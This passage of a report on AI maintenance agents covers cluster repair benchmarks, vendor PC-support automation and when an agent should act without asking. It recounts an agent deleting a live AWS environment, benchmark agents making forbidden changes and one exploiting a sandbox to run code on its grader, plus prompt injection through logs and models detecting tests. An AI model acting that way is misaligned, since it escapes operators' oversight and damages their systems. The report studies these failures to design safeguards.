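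NVIDIA's sandbox, OpenShell, controls which files, networks, credentials and tools an agent can use, according to NVIDIA's material on NemoClaw, the software package on which the operations agent is built. OpenShell enforces these limits in the operating system's kernel, outside the model, so they apply even if the model ignores an instruction such as "do not touch other customers' data". The language models run on NVIDIA's own machines, so the logs don't have to leave the site.

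Isolation matters most when several customers, or tenants, share a cluster. The article's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, describes this isolation most fully. Each tenant gets separate agents, tools, sandboxes and Kubernetes permissions, while the central operations team can see more of the cluster. These limits are useful even if the agent never repairs anything, because without them a read-only agent could still show one tenant's logs to another.

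One lesson from production in the same summary is that read-only investigation builds trust. The agent gathers evidence and recommends a step, and an engineer reviews its reasoning before acting. Under this "ask first" arrangement, a wrong diagnosis wastes some of an engineer's time but does not cause an outage. However, a diagram in the article shows that the agent can also output commands "for issue resolution". The summary gives no figure for how often the diagnoses are right.

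NVIDIA proposes a similar division of labour for industrial machinery in *Building an Analysis AI Agent for Industrial Alarm Management*. When an operator asks about an alarm, the agent looks up past cases and procedures, then returns an observation, a likely cause, a remedy and a recommended action. People carry out the repair.

### SchedMate: the model classifies, a fixed procedure repairs

An agent can also act without approval if the model's role is small enough. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedMate, an addition to a cluster's scheduler with a component that handles crashed training jobs. Restarting a job on another node will probably help if the infrastructure failed, but the job will crash again if the user's code has a bug.

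A job's log may contain thousands of error messages that all follow from one fault, so SchedMate looks for the earliest one. It splits the log into chunks and checks the middle one for errors. If it finds any, it searches the earlier half next; otherwise, it searches the later half. It repeats this until it reaches the first chunk with errors, which takes only about 13 checks for a log of 8,000 chunks. The method assumes that the log is mostly normal before the fault and mostly errors after it.

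A language model then reads the lines around the first error and classifies the failure as a fault in the infrastructure, the training framework or the user's code. For an infrastructure fault, it also identifies the likely component. SchedMate then follows a predefined procedure. If the model identifies a GPU, for instance, SchedMate can run a communication test to confirm the fault, isolate the node, obtain a replacement and restart the job from its last checkpoint.

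Wang and colleagues tested the classification on 300 failed jobs from a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. With a small model of 7 billion parameters, precision was 76% and the F1 score 0.68, which implies a recall of about 61%. So roughly a quarter of the reported infrastructure failures were false alarms, and SchedMate missed about four in ten of the real ones. The accuracy of 90% looks better, but 225 of the 300 jobs had failed for other reasons, so a program that never reported an infrastructure failure would have scored 75%. (The figures don't quite fit together. With 75 infrastructure failures, this precision and F1 score give an accuracy of about 85%.)

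The search for the first error mainly helps small models. The 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.11 when given only the last 500 lines of each log. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.69 on the same lines and 0.68 with the search. An operator can therefore save computing costs by using a small model with the search, or pay for a larger model and skip the search.

In a simulation based on jobs from a real cluster, handling failures this way cut average job completion time by about 12.5%. The experiment on physical GPUs tested SchedMate's scheduling features but not its repairs.

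SchedMate's mistakes have limited consequences. A false alarm triggers a needless test and, if the test doesn't catch the mistake, takes a healthy node out of service for a while. A missed failure leaves a crashed job waiting for a person. The tradeoff is that SchedMate can't carry out repairs that its procedures don't include.

### How often agents get it right

Researchers test more open-ended agents by breaking a running system and giving the agent limited time to fix it. Two early benchmarks of this kind, AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, scored repairs leniently. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench if the alert has cleared. Clark and colleagues point out that in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, a simple loop that keeps restarting programs clears the alert without fixing the defect. Early scores on these benchmarks are therefore only of historical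 interest.

SREGym, which Clark and colleagues published in May 2026, has 90 problems, including 34 taken from the two older benchmarks. The agent first submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair, without learning whether its diagnosis was right. A language model grades the diagnosis with a list of nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdict matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 cases. Software checks the repair by testing that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

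The table shows results for four combinations of agent and model, each with three runs per problem. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stratus is a research agent built for operations. The second figure in each cell is the result with "noise", brief disturbances unrelated to the fault.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
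|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

On the 34 older problems alone, without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 74.5% correctly and repaired 71.6%.

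A correct diagnosis was neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful repair. After a correct diagnosis, the repair succeeded in 68 to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. After a wrong one, it still succeeded in 22 to 62%. Without noise, about one in five of Claude Code's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes it saw that the failure persisted and formed a better hypothesis. Revising the hypothesis is useful, but in hardware maintenance a remedy that works by luck can leave a failing part in service.

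Noise lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the anomaly the agent was pursuing.

The SREGym problem most relevant to failing machines involves a disk that intermittently returns read errors. Stratus and Claude Code attributed the errors to the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk. A single problem is weak evidence, but this result is a bad sign for an agent that is supposed to find broken parts. Scores for the wider group of 13 new kinds of failure are too unreliable to add much. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 28% of them without distractions and 49% with distractions, which are unlikely to have improved its performance.

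### When the right fix still fails

SREGym's results predate the current models. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in October 2026 on 20 tasks in three business applications, giving the agent an hour per task. It doesn't grade diagnoses, but it tests repairs more strictly than the older benchmarks. The system has to stay healthy under traffic for three minutes after the agent stops, and the repair has to survive a restart of the affected service or a recurrence of whatever triggered the fault. The agent must also have left protected data and forbidden settings alone.

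OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result, about 65%, at one of its higher reasoning-effort settings. (The abstract gives 64.3%, but 39 successes in 60 trials, from three attempts at each of 20 tasks, is exactly 65%.) Even if all 60 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 76%. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra repaired 59%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 54%, and the two weakest models, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3, repaired 26%. The gap between the top two is too small to rank them.

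The agents often found the right action quickly but still failed the trial. They took their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every action in the reference solution, yet 672 of those trials failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the system hadn't recovered, for example because a restart was still in progress or the agent hadn't cleaned up duplicate records left by the fault. Almost all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent went on to make another change. In 38 cases, for example, the agent repaired the database connection limit and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

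This suggests that an agent should check the system under load and otherwise leave a finished repair alone. Trials succeeded 70% of the time when the agent made no further changes after the full fix, and 53% of the time when it made more. The comparison is observational, and the further changes may not have caused the lower success rate, since an agent is more likely to keep working when something still looks wrong.

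More reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, moving from the lowest to the highest raised the success rate by 4.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and multiplied the cost by 2.3. An average attempt cost between $0.81 and $6.27, depending on the model, which is small compared with the cost of an idle group of GPU nodes.

Other benchmarks show the same gap between finding a fault and repairing it. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) keeps a system running while overlapping faults arrive through noisy alerts. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often located the fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load increased. Fu and colleagues also cite a study of microservices, R2Act, in which 40 to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. On the database benchmark DBA-Bench, human administrators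 safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

Some benchmarks, such as OpenRCA with its 335 failures, test only diagnosis, using recorded data. On another, Cloud-OpsBench, accuracy reached 76%, but a measure of whether the evidence supported the diagnosis reached only 38%. An engineer who reviews an agent's reasoning before acting may therefore find a correct diagnosis poorly argued, which makes the review harder.

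These percentages don't predict how an agent would perform on a GPU cluster. The tasks mostly involve broken settings and software, and Incident-Arena was designed to expose weaknesses in the best models. An agent would probably do better on routine faults but might do worse on faulty hardware, as the disk problem in SREGym suggests. A wrong hardware repair can also waste hours of testing.

### The disruption at Amazon Web Services

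The best-known case of damage to a live system involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was disrupted in one region. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times attributed the disruption to Kiro, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Gizmodo, Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

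In a published rebuttal, Amazon confirmed a disruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights). The company acknowledged that AI tools were involved but called this a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
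|---|---|---|
| What failed | A customer-facing system for managing costs | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| How long | 13 hours | A "brief" interruption |
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | User error in setting access rights |
| A second AWS outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | "Entirely false" |

Amazon's denial of the second outage appears in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

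The two explanations of the December disruption are compatible. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro issued a destructive command, and the misconfigured role let the command through. Amazon has a point that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But the role would have done no harm if nobody, person or agent, had used it to delete the environment. (Who should answer for such an action is a separate matter.)

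A related dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that internal Amazon documents seen by both outlets had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, that AI wasn't the cause, and that its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. The company's second rebuttal, which Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates to 11 March, concerns incidents at Amazon.com rather than AWS. These incidents are weaker evidence about maintenance agents than the Kiro case, because AI-assisted changes include code that people review and release themselves.

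### Misleading text in logs

An agent can also go wrong because of what it reads. Logs contain a lot of text that the operator didn't write, such as the messages a customer's training job prints or the addresses that visitors request from a web server. Someone could put text there that looks like an instruction to the agent. The harness sends the model its real instructions and the log in the same stream of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Outsiders also write web pages, so an agent that searches the web is exposed to the same attack there.

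Text can mislead an agent unintentionally, as when a user's program reports a GPU failure but the real problem is a bug in its own code. The agents in SREGym were easily distracted by harmless disturbances that nobody had designed to fool them, so a deliberately false clue would probably distract them at least as easily.

The harm a false log message can do depends on the agent's tools. In SchedMate, it can change the model's classification and trigger the wrong standard procedure. The same message could lead an agent with a command line and administrator permissions to take almost any action on the machines it can reach. Marking log text as untrusted and filtering out suspicious passages both help, but an operator shouldn't depend on either.

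### Tools, permissions, rehearsal and undo

Narrow tools can prevent many mistakes. In Incident-Arena, 448 of the 3,000 trials failed because the agent made a change that the task did not permit. Most of these changes affected a part of the system unrelated to the fault. In 57 cases, the agent changed the right setting but to a value outside the permitted range. A tool that accepts only certain settings and a limited range of values would have blocked these changes, although the agent might then have failed in some other way.

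But a narrow tool also blocks unusual repairs that would have worked, and unusual repairs are the main reason to use a language model. A sensible compromise is to give the agent broad read access but few permissions to make changes. If it finds a repair it isn't permitted to make, it can propose that repair to a person.

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, for only as long as it needs them. It shouldn't inherit the rights of the engineer who started it. Kiro reportedly bypassed its usual approvals because it had inherited such rights. Credentials also need protection, and NVIDIA says OpenShell can hold them for the agent. Limits on how many machines one agent can change also matter, because an agent with access to a whole fleet could repeat one mistake on every machine.

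Written instructions restrict agents less reliably than permissions do. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents with incomplete instructions overstepped a boundary in 56 to 68% of runs. Sandboxes can also have flaws. In an earlier version of one Incident-Arena task, an agent exploited one to run its own code on the machine that graded it.

An operator can test an agent by injecting known faults into a copy of the system and checking the agent's repairs. Incident-Arena verifies that the known solution passes each test and that doing nothing fails it, since otherwise a useless agent could score well. The operator can also preview individual actions by having the software list what a command would change before running it. A preview of "delete and recreate" would presumably have shown the deletion.

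An agent that behaves well in a test copy of a system may not do so in production. The copy rarely has the same load as the real system, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Fu and colleagues cite a result in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A maintenance agent should therefore start with few permissions in production, even if it did well in the copy.

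Undo limits the damage when the other defences fail. Stratus can reverse an unsuccessful change and try another, and Clark and colleagues credit this for its having the highest repair rate in SREGym, 78.5%. The evidence for that is weak, because Claude Code, with the same model, was only three points behind, which could easily be chance, and was 15 points ahead of Stratus in the tests with noise. Undo may do less to increase the number of successful repairs than to leave the system in a better state after an unsuccessful one, which these scores don't measure.

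An agent can undo a change to a setting if it records the old value first, but it can't restore a wiped disk without a backup or recover the evidence in memory that a restart erases. It should therefore save what it can before each change and leave irreversible actions to a person.

The operator also has to decide how long to keep the old state. In 782 of Incident-Arena's failed trials, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. If the agent had discarded the old state as soon as the alert cleared, nobody could have restored it when the repair failed. It is safer to keep it at least until the system has restarted successfully under normal load.

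## Repair run by the manufacturer: PCs and customers' servers

Google, ByteDance and Azure run their agents on their own servers, so they can take a broken node out of a job, put in a spare and test the broken one for hours. A manufacturer that repairs PCs works on its customers' machines, most of which hold somebody's work. A spare laptop can't take over within minutes, because some documents and settings may exist only on the broken one.

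Health checks can reach a cluster node at any time, but a laptop may be out of the building and switched off for a week. According to Dell's *SupportAssist for Business PCs Administrator Guide* (2026), the company's software lists a PC as disconnected after 30 days without contact, and IT staff can't open a service request for a disconnected PC.

A server in a customer's own data centre stays in one place with a steady connection, but the customer controls the workload, so the manufacturer can't drain the server before a repair.

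### From a failing disk to a technician

With Dell's repair service, for example, a company installs a program called SupportAssist on its Dell PCs, and its IT staff manage the PCs through a website called TechDirect. Suppose the disk in an employee's laptop is beginning to fail.

SupportAssist sends Dell data such as storage errors, overheating events and the battery's remaining capacity. It collects much of this only while someone is logged in and using the PC. A "proactive" alert means that a part has a fault now. A "predictive" alert means that a part will probably fail, and SupportAssist issues these only for disks and batteries. Dell's *SupportAssist for Business PCs* describes a prediction as a sign of risk, "not a guarantee that a failure will occur".

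TechDirect also gives each PC a health score, which Dell calculates from how heavily the PC's resources are loaded. The score doesn't include hardware failure alerts, so a lightly used laptop with a failing disk could count as healthy.

SupportAssist sorts alerts into two types. A technical support alert needs more troubleshooting, while a dispatch alert points to a part that may need replacing. The customer's administrator sets a rule in advance for handling alerts. One setting holds each alert in TechDirect until someone on the IT staff forwards it to Dell or closes it. The other sends it straight to Dell or to the customer's own help-desk software.

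The first setting is "ask first", so no repair happens if nobody answers. TechDirect marks an unanswered alert as overdue and archives it after 60 days. This evidently surprises some customers, because Dell's *SupportAssist Work Orders Are Not Being Sent* explains that their account may be set not to forward alerts.

When alerts are forwarded to Dell automatically, SupportAssist opens a support request, emails the company's contacts and, depending on the service plan, may have the part sent without anyone's approval. Dell allows this only for hard drives, memory modules, keyboards, mice, batteries and video cards. It doesn't allow it for fans, although SupportAssist can detect a failing one. TechDirect finds the delivery address by comparing the address in the alert with rules for each group of users. If an employee has moved to another city and nobody has updated the rules, the part may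 well go to the wrong office.

A person still decides whether to send a technician. Under the terms in Dell's *Support for Business PCs*, an online or phone technician makes this decision after first trying to diagnose the fault remotely. The diagnosis may take several long sessions, and the customer may have to open the machine. On the business plans, a visit normally follows on the next working day. A replacement disk arrives empty, so the employee needs a backup.

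| Step | Where a person decides | Where software can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the laptop | The employer installs SupportAssist | |
| Raise an alert | | SupportAssist detects or predicts a fault |
| Open a case | IT staff, if alerts wait in TechDirect | SupportAssist, if a rule forwards alerts to Dell |
| Order the part | IT staff or Dell's staff | SupportAssist, for six types of part |
| Send a technician | Dell's technician, after remote diagnosis | |
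| Swap the disk and restore the files | A technician, IT staff or the employee | |

Software can take over the middle of the process only with the employer's permission, and people do all the physical work.

### How early to send a part

A manufacturer and its customer don't benefit equally from early replacements. Suppose a disk and its delivery cost the manufacturer 150 dollars. An unexpected failure costs the manufacturer another 30 dollars in phone support and costs the customer 800 dollars in lost work. An early swap costs the customer 50 dollars in employee time. Let $p$ be the probability that the prediction is right.

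Replacing the disk early costs the manufacturer 150 dollars. Waiting costs it 180 dollars if the disk fails, or $180p$ dollars on average, where $p$ is the probability of failure. Replacing early therefore saves the manufacturer money only if $p$ is above 83%. For the customer, replacing early costs 50 dollars and waiting costs $800p$ dollars on average, so replacing early saves money if $p$ is above about 6%.

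The numbers are invented, and a manufacturer has some reason to act below its own threshold, since customers buy these plans partly for the predictions. But the gap is wide enough that a buyer should ask how likely a failure has to be before the software sends a part, because the customer bears most of the loss from a missed failure and the manufacturer bears most of the loss from a needless dispatch.

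### Automatic repair software from HP

HP's Workforce Experience Platform deals mainly with software faults and overloaded PCs. At its Imagine 2026 event, HP (2026) announced that the platform now attaches a ranked list of AI-generated remedies to every alert, "guiding or automating the steps". An administrator approves each remedy when the platform guides the steps, but may learn of it only afterwards when the platform automates them. HP doesn't say which remedies are guided and which are automated.

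Administrators can also build workflows that start on an alert, an event or a schedule, for example to free up memory or restore the company's required settings. Once a person has approved a workflow, it can run on many PCs without further approval. Dell has a similar feature with ready-made scripts, and customers can add their own. They can also require an administrator's approval before a script makes a repair, an option Dell introduced in an earlier version. HP's announcement mentions no such option and gives no figures for how often its remedies work.

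HP has also opened its Protect and Trace service to other programs. The service can locate, lock or erase a PC almost anywhere, even if it is switched off, which is useful when a laptop is stolen. But erasing the wrong PC destroys any files that aren't backed up, so a company should require a person's approval before any workflow erases a PC.

### Lenovo's servers and support operation

Lenovo began selling Premier Support Plus for Servers in 2026. Its monitoring software automatically looks for early signs of a fault, opens a support case and orders the part. For critical problems, Lenovo aims to have someone on site within four hours, although in the small print it describes response times as targets, not commitments. Customers can pay extra for a commitment to repair the server within six hours.

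Lenovo's announcement doesn't mention moving the customer's work off the server, so a technician who arrives within four hours may have to wait for the customer's staff to do it. Some Lenovo servers can carry out memory repairs on their own, but otherwise the automation seems to end with the order for the part.

The company makes bigger claims for its support operation as a whole. *Lenovo’s AI-Native Support Services Transformation* (2026), by the analyst firm Technology Business Research, cites Lenovo's figure that AI automation plays a part in 98% of its more than 9.6 million weekly support interactions. This figure measures how widely Lenovo uses AI, not how much the AI decides. A call in which a person made every decision would presumably count if software had translated or summarised it.

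Lenovo's Agentic Intelligent Resolver, an agent for routine cases, is closer to a maintenance agent. It reportedly fixes 50% of problems at first contact and transfers fewer than 5% of cases to a person, which leaves at least 45% with neither outcome. Some of those customers may get a work order or solve the problem on a second attempt, and others may give up, but TBR doesn't break the figure down. Lenovo's voice agent recognises what callers want 97% of the time but fixes 30% of their problems at first contact, so understanding a request is easier than fixing the problem.

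TBR credits a tool that advises support staff during calls with making Lenovo 50% more efficient and cutting handling time by 20%. These figures are also hard to reconcile, because a 20% cut in handling time lets staff handle only 25% more calls per hour. The efficiency figure must include something else.

TBR doesn't disclose whether Lenovo paid for the report. The firm calls itself independent, but it also offers custom consulting, and its analysts repeat Lenovo's marketing terms and list its awards without criticism. This doesn't prove that Lenovo sponsored the report, but the figures come from Lenovo and deserve about as much weight as those in a press release.

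### Wrong repairs and needless visits

TBR's report doesn't count wrong diagnoses, failed repairs or needless dispatches. The nearest figure is a 10% improvement in the rate of repeat repairs, but TBR gives no starting rate and doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. None of the results has a comparison group, unlike those from Google's live trial of HardwareDx. Similarly, the performance page that Dell offers its customers counts alerts, detected issues and remediated issues, but not false alarms.

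Lenovo has one older result on wrong repairs, from the Asia-Pacific region. Its contact-centre staff chose which parts to send with the help of an AI tool that drew on past repairs, including the symptoms, the customer's location and the time of year. Lenovo reports that the share of repairs that were right the first time rose by 26%, but doesn't make clear whether this means 26 percentage points. The same project also retrained more than 3,800 field engineers, according to Lenovo, so the tool may explain only part of the rise. The project won an industry award in 2023, so the result predates the agents of 2026 and is weak evidence about them.

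*Invest in a support package for business devices*, an undated report from the testing company Principled Technologies, describes a test with a failing hard drive in machines covered by Dell, HP and Lenovo services. Only Dell's software identified the fault. A test with one bad drive is weak evidence of how many failures each service would catch, and no evidence of how often it would replace a good drive. Dell acknowledges that it commissioned two other tests from the same company, in 2018 and 2019.

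A useful trial would randomly assign PCs of the same model to automatic or ordinary support, then count the hours employees lost, the working parts replaced and the repairs that had to be redone. Manufacturers are well placed to run one because they already have the repair records and could test returned parts.

Lenovo nevertheless wants to go further. In LeMagIT's *Avec ServiceNow, Lenovo promet de trancher dans les coûts du support IT*, Rakshit Ghura, a vice-president at the company, describes an offer to run a customer's IT help desk for $7 million a year if it now costs $10 million. He says that Lenovo wants to make the platform behind it fully autonomous, and that the technology is ready but the security isn't. He expects the options to be clearer in 12 to 18 months. If the fee is fixed, Lenovo will have a strong reason to avoid needless visits, but a weaker one to count the time that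 the customer's employees spend on repairs that don't work.

### Microsoft: diagnosis without repair

Microsoft's Copilot, the AI assistant in Windows 11, does much less on its own. In July 2026 Microsoft began to release PC Insights, an experimental feature that lets Copilot read the state of the PC and answer questions about it. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Copilot now tells you what’s slowing down your PC* (2026) lists what it can read, based on a support document and references in the app's code. The list includes processor and memory use, battery health, connected devices, network status and the sizes of folders. Copilot can't read the contents of a file unless the user gives it access. (Copilot itself can take up a gigabyte of memory while idle, which is awkward in a tool for finding out why a PC is slow.)

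Before Copilot reads anything, the user can allow access for the current session, allow all similar requests or refuse, as Mynavi News' *Windows 11のCopilot、PCの状態を把握して質問に回答する「PC Insights」を展開* (2026) reports. Copilot leaves any repair to the user.

Microsoft demonstrated a Copilot troubleshooting feature for Windows 11 at its Ignite conference in November 2026. The user describes a problem, such as a Bluetooth headset that has stopped working, and Copilot scans the system for possible causes and suggests what to try. *Copilot is about to become Windows 11’s AI tech support* (Endicott, 2026) presents this as an alternative to searching support forums. The scan is read-only, according to Clubic's *Sur Windows 11, Copilot pourra bientôt vous aider* (2026), so Copilot can't change a setting or apply a fix. Microsoft has not said exactly which data the scan will cover or when the feature will be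 released. *'Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?'* (Allan, 2026) adds that it will be available only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models locally.

This is the most cautious of the four companies' products, and the only one in which the user starts the diagnosis. It can't help when Windows won't start, but Windows 11 has a separate feature for that, quick machine recovery, which Microsoft developed after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. After repeated failed starts, the PC can load a small recovery system, connect to the internet and look for a fix from Microsoft. It can install only a fix that Microsoft has already prepared, so it suits software faults that affect many PCs, not a single broken disk. In November 2025 Microsoft also announced "new recovery tools" for use on a larger scale (Microsoft, 2025).

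### Who consents, and who can refuse

On a company laptop, the employer gives consent on the employee's behalf. According to Dell's setup advice, SupportAssist runs in the background by default, and employees can't interact with it unless the employer turns on an interface. An administrator can also allow Dell's support staff to scan PCs, install updates and remove malware remotely. Dell notifies the contacts the employer has named, who are probably IT staff. The same repair can therefore be "act and report" for the IT department and "act silently" for the employee.

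The company that owns the machines can refuse a repair in several ways. It can hold or close an alert, turn off automatic updates or stay one version behind the latest. Under some Dell and Lenovo plans it can keep a failed drive, so that its data stays on site. Employees have fewer options, but they can evidently stop some actions, since Dell's records include a category for those that the PC's user cancelled.

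An unlimited right to refuse repairs would be hard to justify on a work laptop. An employee who keeps putting off a disk replacement puts the company's data at risk, and one who blocks a security update may endanger other PCs. A right to postpone the repair for a few days, with a clear deadline, would protect the employee's work in most cases. The owner of a home PC is usually also its user, so there is less reason to override a refusal. Dell's version for home PCs also predicts disk and battery failures, and Dell says it informs the user as it starts the process of fixing them.

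### Restarts and lost work

Many software repairs take effect only after a restart. A training job can resume from its last checkpoint, but a half-written email or a form in a web browser may have no saved copy. Even an idle PC may have unsaved work open, so the agent can't easily tell how much work a restart would destroy.

Dell lets administrators have SupportAssist run all remote scans and updates without involving the user, and also hide the notice that a restart is needed. If they hide it, the PC doesn't restart automatically (which implies that it may if the notice is on), and new drivers and firmware take effect only when the user next restarts it. Hiding the notice protects open work, but the user may not know that a repair is waiting. On a laptop that is only ever put to sleep, the repair could wait for weeks.

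If a PC hasn't restarted for seven days, one of Dell's ready-made scripts shows the user a message and restarts the PC only if the user agrees. Administrators can also limit updates to certain hours, but an employee can still lose work during an overnight update if they left a document open or a long calculation running.

On its top service plans, Dell lets administrators return a PC's files and settings to an earlier state or undo a driver update. This helps if an update causes a fault, but it can't recover text that the user never saved.

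### What telemetry reveals about employees

The data that helps to find a fault can also show how someone works. SupportAssist records how long each program was in active use, how long it ran in total and how often it crashed. TechDirect shows averages of these figures for the whole fleet and offers application data for individual PCs. Alerts include details of the user who was logged in. Because SupportAssist collects this data only during active use, a gap in the data may suggest that an employee wasn't working that day, although the laptop may have been offline.

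Dell tells customers that it uses only "system state info" for troubleshooting, which may be accurate. The software also collects application data, which the employer can view for other reasons.

Lenovo is more open about its plans to go beyond repair. Ghura told LeMagIT that the company can build profiles of typical users from anonymised telemetry. They are meant first to show which software employees use, so that the employer can decide who gets a licence. They can also identify people who need special equipment or programs. Data used this way can't be fully anonymous, since a licence or a laptop has to go to a particular person. HP lets IT and human resources departments use Microsoft Teams to send employees messages, such as requests to remove unused software, and to gather information about their mood.

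Predicting a disk failure doesn't require a record of how long someone spent in each program, but slow or crashing applications are harder to diagnose without such data. An employer could collect hardware readings all the time but application data only while investigating a reported problem, and tell employees when it is collecting application data.

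## Acting first and telling people afterwards

An employee whose laptop restarts overnight may learn of the repair the next morning or not at all. The owner of a training job may likewise find out late or never that an agent has removed one of the job's nodes. Whether that matters depends mainly on what the action would destroy if it were a mistake, and on how much harm waiting for an answer would have caused.

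### Draining a node and wiping a disk

Suppose a check suggests that one GPU in a 1,000-GPU training job is producing wrong numbers. The agent can drain the node and restart the job with a spare. If the GPU turns out to be healthy, the operator puts the node back into service. Now suppose a server's disk looks corrupted, and the agent can wipe it and reinstall the software. If the disk held the only copy of some data, nobody can recover that data after the wipe.

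| Arrangement | Draining the node | Wiping the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | The job may compute nonsense until someone answers | The owner can refuse, or copy the data first |
| Act unless vetoed | A few minutes' delay gives the job's owner a chance to object | The owner is protected only by reading the warning in time |
| Act and report | The operator can return a healthy node to service | The owner hears of the loss too late to prevent it |
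| Act silently | A healthy node may sit in repair with nobody to question it | The owner discovers the loss when looking for the data |

"Act and report" is usually the best of the four options for draining a node. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, and draining one node out of thousands is among the cheapest kinds of shutdown.

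The wipe calls for "ask first". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a question that comes after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". A veto period is not much safer, because at three in the morning silence probably means that nobody has seen the warning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead wants agents to pause before consequential actions and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision. (Such a record may also serve as legal evidence later.)

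An agent can fix a fault before employees notice it and still tell them about the repair afterwards. If it tells no one, people can't correct it when it keeps making the same mistake. The title of an opinion piece by Ayres (2026), *When IT works best, employees never notice*, presents silent repair as the ideal, and Lenovo similarly aims to fix faults before customers notice them.

### When to act without asking

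A simple calculation shows when an agent should skip the question. Let $p$ be the probability that the fault is real, $L$ the loss from waiting for an answer if it is, $W$ the cost of a needless repair, and $H$ the cost of asking, such as an engineer's interrupted work. Assume for now that the person always judges correctly. The costs, on top of those of a repair that is needed anyway, are:

| | The fault is real | There is no fault |
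|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | $W$ |
| Ask first | $L + H$ | $H$ |

Acting at once costs $(1-p)W$ on average, and asking costs $pL + H$. Acting is cheaper when $(1-p)W < pL + H$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{W - H}{W + L}$$

In the drain example, if the GPU is faulty, waiting half an hour for an answer would waste half an hour of work on 1,000 GPUs, so $L$ is 500 GPU-hours. If it is healthy, draining the node would put its eight GPUs through two hours of unnecessary tests (16 GPU-hours) and make the whole job wait 11 minutes for a restart (183 GPU-hours), so $W$ is 199 GPU-hours. This assumes that the job saves a checkpoint first. With $H = 0$, the threshold is 199/699, or 0.28. The agent should drain the node if the probability of a fault is above that threshold, even if the alarm is more likely false than true.

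If a needless wipe destroys data that took 20,000 GPU-hours to compute, and waiting still costs 500, the threshold is 20,000/20,500, or 0.98.

Engineers confirmed 80% of Falcon's alerts at ByteDance, and that precision would easily justify a drain. A single check with a precision of 16%, as in the illustrative fleet with few faulty nodes, would not, so the agent should run a second check or ask a person. Even the precision of "over 95%" per part that Wen and colleagues report for HardwareDx may be too low to justify the wipe.

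The threshold also depends on how long an answer takes. If nobody answers for eight hours, until morning, $L$ rises to 8,000 GPU-hours, and the thresholds fall to 0.02 for the drain and 0.71 for the wipe. An operator who wants people to approve wipes therefore needs people who answer quickly. Making the wipe reversible is cheaper. If the agent sets the old disk aside for a week and installs a blank one, a mistake does little more harm than a needless drain, and the threshold falls to about the drain's.

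Besides acting or asking, an agent can do nothing. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* worked out this three-way choice for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was moderate and opened the calendar if it was high. In the drain example, suppose that ignoring a real fault loses five hours of work, or 5,000 GPU-hours, and that asking counts as a loss of 50. If the fault is real with probability $p$, asking is better than ignoring when $500p + 50 < 5{,}000p$, which means $p$ is above about 1%. Acting is better than asking when $p$ is above 149/699, or about 21%, so the agent should ask only when $p$ is between 1% and 21%.

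### Where the rule breaks down

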